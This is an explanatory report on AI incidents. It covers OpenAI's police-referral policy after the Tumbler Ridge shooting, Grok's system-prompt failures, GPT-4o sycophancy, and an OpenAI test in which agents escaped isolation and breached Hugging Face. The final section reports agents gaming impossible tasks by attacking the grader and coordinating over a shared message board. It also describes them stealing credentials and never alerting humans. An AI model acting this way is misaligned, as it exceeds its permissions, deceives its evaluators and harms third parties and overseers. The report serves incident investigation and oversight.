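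Who made the final decision is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge.

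Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in these decisions. In his published statement, he didn't name the person who decided or say whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Internal records could probably settle both points. If a manager did overrule trained investigators, the written reasons would be important evidence because they would show whether the manager disagreed about the danger or was worried about something else.

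### The second account

Van Rootselaar also had a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found this account only after the attacker's name became public. Mother Jones reports that, on the second account, ChatGPT gave her tactical advice and helped her avoid its safeguards. If so, the ban only moved her activity to an account that OpenAI hadn't noticed.

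According to Infobae, OpenAI said in its November court filing that use of "the account" averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. But OpenAI closed the first account in June, so either the figures combine both accounts or she was already using the second one before the ban. If she was already using it, OpenAI would have had to search for her existing accounts when it closed the first, because watching for new sign-ups would have missed the second.

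According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a ban may include closing a user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. A ban is a reasonable way to stop a model from helping someone, but it doesn't remove a gun from their home.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had revised its referral rules "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. These experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, means and time for OpenAI to refer an account. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account under these rules.

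The company made four further commitments:

- to keep improving the referral criteria with the Canadian government
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- to direct users in distress to local help
- to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically

OpenAI described the resulting process in April. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI still notifies the police only when it sees "an imminent and credible risk", but it has changed the evidence it will accept for such a risk. Altman apologised to the town the same month.

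Global News asked when the earlier changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI relaxed its rules before February 2026, it could have reviewed its recent bans for violence again and might have referred Van Rootselaar in time. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon later asked the company for a similar reassessment of every message it had flagged in the past year.

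OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account now is also hard to evaluate, because everyone who reads the file knows what happened next. A fairer test would be to remove the names, mix the file with similar cases that ended harmlessly, and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise any of them. This would also show how many of the harmless users the new rules would refer to the police.

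### Demands from Canada

Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa in February. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless the company changed quickly. In Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), Solomon said the Canadian AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" by April. The legal clinic CIPPIC describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police.

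British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had more trouble getting information. The office asked OpenAI about its policies and its exchanges with Van Rootselaar, and opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply. In September, it ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who are still investigating the shooting, said in September that every company they had asked for information had complied.

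### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 people who were at the school sued on 2 September. The province and the local school district sued on 21 September. They allege in their complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". They accuse OpenAI of negligence, of aiding and abetting the shooting and of selling a defective product.

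By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss them all. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, that the US constitution's free speech protection covers chatbot conversations, and that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. It had earlier asked to move the cases to British Columbia, although the province had chosen to sue in California. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear that request on 17 December.

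On 3 December Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making explosives and other weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law as reasons to keep the logs secret. Corley replied that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. The logs should let outsiders judge what the reviewers could see in June 2025. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

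### How low should the threshold be?

A company that refers people to the police will sometimes be wrong, and the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone, $B$ the expected benefit of referring a real attacker and $C$ the harm of referring an innocent person. A referral does more good than harm if $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

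If the benefit $B$ is 999 times the harm, the company should refer anyone with more than a one in 1,000 chance of attacking. Among people at exactly that level of risk, it would refer 999 innocent people to the police for each attacker. If the police could stop only a tenth of the attackers they heard about, $B$ would fall by 90% and the threshold would rise to about 1%.

A mass shooting is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit that there is a strong argument for referring people to the police even when they are unlikely to attack anyone. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision "a missed opportunity" in the Straits Times report, though she acknowledged that protecting privacy is difficult.

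However, nobody knows $p$ accurately. Future attackers are so rare that most flags will be false, and reviewers have few real cases to learn from. False flags can also seriously harm innocent people. OpenAI gave the distress of an unannounced police visit as a reason for caution, and a visit could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University quoted by TechCentral.ie, warns that biased monitoring tools could flag minority groups more often.

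The formula also leaves out people who are never referred. Someone with frightening thoughts may stop describing them to a chatbot for fear that the police will come, and may not tell anyone else. If a lower threshold discourages enough people from seeking help, it could lead to some deaths even as it prevents others. There is little evidence on how large this effect is for chatbots.

Some critics object to AI companies taking on a policing role at all. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told the Straits Times that AI companies could become "deputised as a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks, in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, how far the state should compel private companies to work for it. But OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read some of them. A ban on police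 referrals would leave that surveillance in place and stop OpenAI from using it when it might save someone.

It makes more sense to lower the threshold for police referral somewhat when users discuss real places or people, and to publish the results. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) prioritizes transparency over more referrals, but a company could do both. Each year, it could report how many users it referred, how many the police considered dangerous and how many were false alarms. People need those numbers to tell whether a threshold is too high or too low.

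A company can also contact someone other than the police. OpenAI now notifies some parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. This can be risky when the family is also in danger, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother. Even so, a step less drastic than calling the police might have seemed suitable in her case because, in Corley's words, she had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

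### The therapist's duty to protect

One plaintiff, whose wife was among the victims, argues that OpenAI had a duty like that of a psychotherapist. That duty comes from a court case about a killing in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens, for example by warning that person.

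The comparison works in some respects. Like the psychologist, OpenAI learned privately of possible violence that outsiders could not have discovered. The court decided that confidentiality has to give way when someone's life is in danger, and that reasoning doesn't depend on the listener being a doctor. A ban is also roughly like a therapist refusing to see the patient again, which would seem an inadequate response to the danger.

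The comparison with therapists is weaker in other respects. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and has training in assessing threats. Chinmayi Sharma points out that AI companies lack that expertise and have no professional licence that could be revoked, although OpenAI has since brought in outside experts. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told TechCentral.ie that current law doesn't recognise the same "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user as between a therapist and a patient. California has also limited therapists' liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Visitors to a mall are hard to identify, and OpenAI says the chats never mentioned the school.

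The analogy therefore supports a new law better than it supports a claim that OpenAI broke an existing one. Such a law should specify what evidence triggers a referral and protect companies that make reasonable decisions. Otherwise, companies might report almost everyone to avoid lawsuits. Tarasoff's case also shows that a call to the police may not be enough. The RCMP already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health and the guns. A report about her chats might or might not have persuaded officers to remove the guns again.

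### Users who asked about biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on another group of users whom OpenAI had banned. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises the report, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some got step-by-step answers that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it adds little independent confirmation.

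Many of these users were probably just curious, and some may have been students or health researchers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking such researchers. Any one of these users may well have been less likely to be planning an attack than someone describing a shooting at a real mall. But a biological attack could kill far more people, which makes $B$ larger and justifies a referral at a lower $p$.

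The imminence test is especially unsuitable for biological weapons. Someone who wants to make one may need months to get materials and learn the techniques, and would not look like an imminent threat until very late. Banning the user also achieves less, because they can keep any instructions the model has already given.

People could investigate hundreds of cases individually. If there were 500 and each took two hours, one person could finish in about half a year. Reviewers could refer users to the police if they also expressed a wish to hurt people or tried to buy materials, and leave alone those who were only curious. OpenAI may have done some of this and found nobody who met its threshold.

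OpenAI also had more to lose from these referrals than from the one in Canada, because it would have had to tell the authorities what its own model had answered to explain why it was worried about a user. No public evidence shows that this influenced the company, but it is a good reason to have an outsider check a sample of the cases it decides not to refer.

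## Grok and GPT-4o failures caused by the companies' own changes

In three incidents in 2025, chatbots gave bad answers because their providers had changed them, whereas in the espionage and Tumbler Ridge cases users had turned a model to harmful ends. In April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The other two incidents involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs on the social network X. Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May and praised Hitler in July.

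### Grok in May: an edit before dawn

X users can tag @grok in a post to get a public reply from the bot. On 14 May 2025, people who asked about baseball, animals or taxes got replies about the supposed genocide of white South Africans, a claim that experts and a South African court have rejected. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked about a pitcher's pay and got an answer that didn't mention baseball.

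Because so many unrelated users were affected on the same day, a change by xAI was a more likely cause than a jailbreak. An attack was still possible, since Grok reads posts on X and Willison had reported in February that planted posts could influence its replies to other people. The change history could settle the question, as it records the date and exact wording of each edit to the bot's instructions, the account that made the edit and anyone who approved it.

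xAI evidently found the answer there. In a statement on 15 May, which VentureBeat reproduces, it said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. the day before. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI gave the time in Pacific Standard Time, although California was on daylight time, so the edit happened at either 3:15 or 4:15 local time. An hour's error matters when an investigator is matching an edit to the first bad replies.

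xAI restored the earlier prompt, The Decoder reports. But the statement didn't include the wording of the edit, the editor's name or the time of the repair, so outsiders can't calculate how long the fault lasted.

xAI said only that someone had "circumvented" its review of prompt changes. It had a similar problem in February, when an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said the employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Both times, xAI apparently required review but had no technical barrier to enforce it. The May edit set off the incident, but the root cause was more likely the lack of a barrier, which xAI had known about for almost three months.

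Many people saw a different explanation in one of Grok's replies, which attributed the failure to a "rogue employee". Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* later attributed that phrase to the company, but it doesn't appear in xAI's statement. A chatbot's account of its own failure is poor evidence because the model normally can't see the change history and may just produce a plausible story.

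xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### GPT-4o: good measurements and uneasy testers

OpenAI's failure in April was harder to trace to one edit, because the company had retrained the model. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

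The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

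A user trial is a particularly bad way to detect flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and those ratings were also among the results it checked in the trial. A model that learned to flatter people would score well in both training and the trial. The testers were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so their doubts deserved more weight than their vague wording suggested.

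By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, then started restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours, and some users had the faulty version for up to five days. A prompt change is a useful stopgap because it takes less time than replacing a model across a large service.

Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published differences between GPT-4o's system prompts before and after the rollback, as clues to the cause. Comparing prompts can't reveal a change in training. Some of the differences may also be part of the repair rather than the fault, because OpenAI had edited the prompt as a stopgap in between.

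OpenAI's blocking safety tests had mostly concerned malicious users. The company then said that deception, unreliability, an unsuitable personality and similar problems could also block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also promised a sycophancy test, an optional early trial for some updates, and release notes that describe known limitations.

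This is a sensible change. Testers will sometimes delay a good update, but waiting a week to investigate a hunch does little harm compared with sending a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people. Companies seldom announce the launches they have blocked, so outsiders can check the release notes but will have trouble telling how strictly OpenAI follows the rule.

### Grok in July: old instructions come back

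xAI's second failure combined a provider's change with deliberate provocation. The order of events is important, so the table gives all times in Pacific Time.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "significantly" improved Grok |
| Weekend of 4–6 | xAI adds a published instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| Sunday 6 | Gizmodo reports a reply repeating an antisemitic trope about Hollywood |
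| Monday 7, about 11 p.m. | A code update starts adding old instructions to the bot's prompt |
| Tuesday 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts investigating |
| Tuesday 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| Night of 11–12 | xAI apologises, publishes its explanation and switches the bot back on |

The code update was live for just over 16 hours, which agrees with xAI's published figure. Press reports of an evening shutdown also fit, since 3:13 p.m. in California is 6:13 p.m. in New York.

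According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was in code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model gets the request. The update added instructions that xAI had stopped using. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

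xAI found the responsible lines through ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what difference it makes. It named three lines: the one about offending people, the one about tone, and one that asked for engaging, humanlike replies. By its account, these lines made Grok put matching the earlier posts in a thread ahead of refusing an unsavoury request.

### Why "users baited it" is an incomplete explanation

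Users did deliberately provoke Grok. A troll account with a Jewish-sounding surname posted a cruel comment about children who had died in a Texas flood. Another user then asked Grok which historical figure could best deal with such people, and Grok named Hitler. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

But baiting can't explain why Grok's replies became so much worse on that particular day. People had been provoking the bot long before that week, as anyone who puts a bot on a public social network should expect. In June, according to eWeek, it had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references in July came without any prompting.

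A comparison of the two conditions makes this clearer. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 ordinary threads and 1,000 in which someone baits the bot. They replay each thread once with the normal instructions and once with the old ones added. The numbers of hateful replies in this table are invented:

| | Normal instructions | Old instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threads | 0 | 3 |
| Baiting threads | 2 | 150 |

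Without the baiting, the number of hateful replies falls from 150 to three, and without the old instructions it falls to two. Most of the harm required both, so by a strict definition each is a root cause. But the company can remove only the instructions, and if investigators looked no further than the users' baiting, the instructions would stay in place for others to exploit.

Another possible cause is the model itself. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to a system prompt couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, xAI hadn't trained Grok well enough to resist a bad instruction. Engineers could test this by giving the same threads and instructions to another model. If the other model produced five hateful replies instead of 150, deleting the instructions would have stopped Grok's hateful replies without fixing its weakness to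 bad instructions.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, rejected that view in an August letter to members of Congress. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and said that the model and the other services using it were unaffected, according to Jewish Insider. This is good evidence that the failure wouldn't have happened without the added instructions, but it doesn't show that a better-trained model would have followed them.

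xAI's explanation also leaves out the changes it made over the weekend. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes the Hollywood reply that Gizmodo had reported on Sunday, more than a day before the code update. That reply was much milder than the praise for Hitler, but the later update can't have caused it. Willison's first guess was that the weekend's "politically incorrect" instruction was to blame for everything, and he noted xAI's different explanation when it came out. Most likely, the weekend changes pushed Grok's answers in the same direction and the code update made them far worse.

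### Testing a suspected change

Investigators use the same basic method in all three cases. They list what changed shortly before the first bad output, replay the same prompts on the versions from before and after each change, and undo the change that seems responsible. If the fault disappears, they have probably found the cause, or at least the update that contains it.

Grok's replies can depend on the thread and on search results, so a fair comparison of the old and new versions requires a saved copy of what the model received, as well as repeated runs. A company that has overwritten the old prompt or discarded the old model can't make this comparison.

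Testing changes one at a time can miss a harmful combination, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Ablations have the same problem. If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, removing only one makes no difference, and an engineer may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. xAI's old instructions had 11 lines, so testing every combination would have required $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ versions of the prompt. A shortcut is to remove each line in turn from the full set and add each line by itself to a clean prompt, which takes only 22 versions. xAI hasn't published how many versions it tested or how much each line contributed.

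A rollback stops the harm but doesn't show which part of the update caused it. It can also mislead investigators if they change something else at the same time. Before switching Grok back on, xAI deleted the old instructions and restructured the surrounding code, so the bot's better behaviour doesn't prove that the instructions were the cause. The ablations are stronger evidence, as are xAI's simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies. Engineers can also restore the suspected change in an isolated copy of the system and see whether the fault returns.

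A rollback also cannot undo what a model has already published. Within days, xAI discovered that when people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July incident and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", which the bot had called itself on 8 July. xAI fixed this with another prompt change.

### Who may change a live system

For companies, controlling who can change the product is as important as controlling who can read conversations. Improperly opening a log violates the privacy of the people in it, but an employee who edits a live system prompt can change the bot's answers for every user within minutes. If the edit leaves no record, investigators will also find it much harder to tell a jailbreak from the provider's own mistake.

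A written rule that a colleague must approve each prompt change is weak if anyone can ignore it. The release software can enforce the rule by rejecting any prompt that a second authorised person hasn't approved. For emergencies, a company can allow one person to restore an earlier approved version without a second approval.

This would probably have stopped the May edit, but perhaps not the July failure, which Lim described as an "unintended update". A reviewer could have approved the code without realising it would revive old instructions. To catch such a change, a company has to check the complete text the model receives, including anything other software adds. It could compute a hash of the standing instructions in each request and raise an alarm if it didn't match the hash of the approved version. The 11 extra lines would have set off the alarm on the first request.

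Testing should cover such updates too. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked whether xAI had followed a different process for its 4 July release and whether tests had shown signs of antisemitism before the May and July updates. Lim wrote that xAI does "extensive evaluations" before any Grok update. Either xAI didn't count the code change as a Grok update, or its tests contained too few hostile threads.

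The rules also have to apply to the people in charge, because a second check offers little protection if the owner can tell the checker to approve a change. After the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, a group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok the Pentagon would use. There is no public evidence that Musk ordered the May edit, and Babuschkin said Musk wasn't involved in the February one.

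### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did start publishing its prompts, and this was useful at first. When it fixed the surname problem in July 2025, anyone could see the new wording and the date on GitHub. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company that November with releasing its prompts regularly, and found no such openness at Google DeepMind or Meta.

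However, Willison found that the published prompts had never included the line about offending politically correct people. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to automate the process. Even an automatic process would not have revealed the July instructions if it had published only the main prompt, without the text that other code added.

The company has since stopped keeping this record up to date. In late September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the last update to the prompts was on 18 November 2025. At least one of Grok's prompts very probably changed in those ten months. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the system prompts of its chat products. He also turned Anthropic's prompts into a searchable timeline that lets people compare the wording on different dates (Willison,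 2026, *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*). People can't make the same comparison for recent changes to Grok's prompts.

Outsiders can't tell whether xAI added the second check on prompt changes that it had promised. The July incident shows that eight weeks after the promise, the company's controls still didn't cover every way instructions could reach Grok.

The evidence on the monitoring team is also discouraging. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but didn't disable the bot until after 3 p.m., at least three hours later. The delay doesn't prove that nobody was on duty, and the worst posts may have come late in the day. But a team set up to respond quickly should have had the authority to switch off the bot while engineers looked for the cause.

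Later incidents are weaker evidence about these promises. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes another urgent investigation in March 2026, after users prompted Grok to produce racist posts. Grok has also made sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent, prompting several official investigations. Both cases suggest that Grok's safeguards remained weak, but a model can produce such material on request without anyone having changed it. An August 2026 fault that made Grok answer in gibberish looks more like an error by xAI, which acknowledged a temporary bug and fixed it.

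In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload the entire folder they ran it in to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded his passwords and private documents. xAI turned off data retention by default, promised to delete the files and published the tool's more than 800,000 lines of code. But it released the code without its earlier versions, so outsiders can see what the program does now but not when xAI added the uploads or who approved them.

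## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and its outside investigators

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. No user had jailbroken a model. The investigation is unusually well documented. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of many events to the minute, and three outside researchers published their own report the same day.

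In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must retrieve a secret code by exploiting a particular vulnerability in a program it is given. Some of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. Agents looking for a way to cheat left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and used flaws in the store to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they eventually ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

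### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before they realised what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
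| 5–6 July | An outage of the package store, and signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the store and told its maker about the flaw; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving the store's accounts | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
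| 20 July | Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had collected | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The team that noticed the agents in May had found both of the behaviours that later made the attack possible. The responders in June also recognised that agents were using the store as a message board. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had to judge how serious the outage was. They still didn't know about the board or understand its significance, although one group of employees had seen it almost six weeks earlier.

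The decision of 27 June is easier to understand, because a test of hacking ability naturally sets off hacking alerts, and the responders were right that ExploitGym was the source. But that didn't make the activity harmless. They could have asked whether the agents were attacking only the programs assigned to them. Scanning the research network was not part of any task. The agents had also gained administrator control of the store the evening before, although OpenAI gives no sign that the responders knew this.

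OpenAI did much more in July, but it treated the outage mainly as a software problem. It took the store offline, preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed. They soon found a different flaw to exploit and a new way to leave messages. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, so the model may have learned to look for them, which rebuilding the store couldn't change. The root cause included the agents' reasons for trying to get out, as well as the flaw that first let them out.

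OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face's live systems, which ran from 11 to 13 July. It discovered its role because agents in later runs attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and triggered an alert. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face might therefore have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

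OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public the next day. Containment took longer. By 23 July staff reported they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Who could stop the run

OpenAI doesn't name anyone who had the authority to stop the test in June. The on-call staff "advised" that stopping it was unnecessary, but it's unclear who would have made the decision if they had advised the opposite. The company promises to "clarify decision rights" in its reform plan, so the staff may not have known who had that authority.

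Under the plan, OpenAI will specify which behaviours require escalation, how severe each one is and which teams must take part. It will also decide who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart could have mattered most in this case, because the intrusion came after testing resumed on 7 July.

In June, the responders let the run continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI's monitoring system now pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

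On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, starting at 14:43, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, and later took full control of a machine. If the 30 minutes had started with the alert, the pause would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents reached the secrets.

The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, which waste computing time and annoy researchers. But staff can restart a paused test, so it is reasonable to pause one on weaker evidence than a company would need to ban a customer or call the police.

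OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what this incident looked like when it expanded the system, and the next one may look different. An early alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach but did not prevent it.

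### Three investigators, six days

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called for a structured way to investigate such incidents. It wanted companies to log them systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Investigators would mainly try to find out what motives drove the misbehaviour and how they arose from training and deployment.

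METR published that proposal on 28 July and the next day agreed with OpenAI on an inquiry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

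The agreement limited the outside investigators to seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and how the agents worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope, although METR had just called them central. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope. The investigators therefore didn't examine the missed alerts, and everything the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

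The inquiry was supposed to last two days. On the first visit, which ended on 31 July, the three investigators began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more, along with a full copy of the message board late on the last day. They told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions. After a second visit in early August, they warned that the transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back on 15 August to study about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

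The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators checked how complete it was by having AI agents search for the writers of 100 random messages from the board. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely writer for six more, but could not place the last one. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, so the set was probably good enough for studying the message board. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for use of the board, so the set could easily be missing agents that misbehaved without using it.

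This check was probably the most useful thing the investigators did. The early transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and a company that chooses evidence this way tends to find what it already suspects. With the larger set, the three investigators could establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They would have missed some of their most important findings if they had published after the first visit.

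### Why the agents attacked

The impossible tasks were an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/0.22}{0.07/0.78}\approx 47.$$

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked, because they believed it would reject a correct code obtained by cheating. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. An AI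 model classified the agents and the investigators didn't check its work closely, so the exact shares are unreliable.

The difference affects the remedy. OpenAI could protect the answers better if the agents were only trying to get them, but agents trying to deceive the grader would have had a reason to attack even a site that contained no answers.

The agents had instructions to use only the intended vulnerability, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some received requests from other agents, but neither OpenAI nor an attacker had directed the intrusion, so it fits NIST's idea of an uninstructed action well. Only three to six agents in the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

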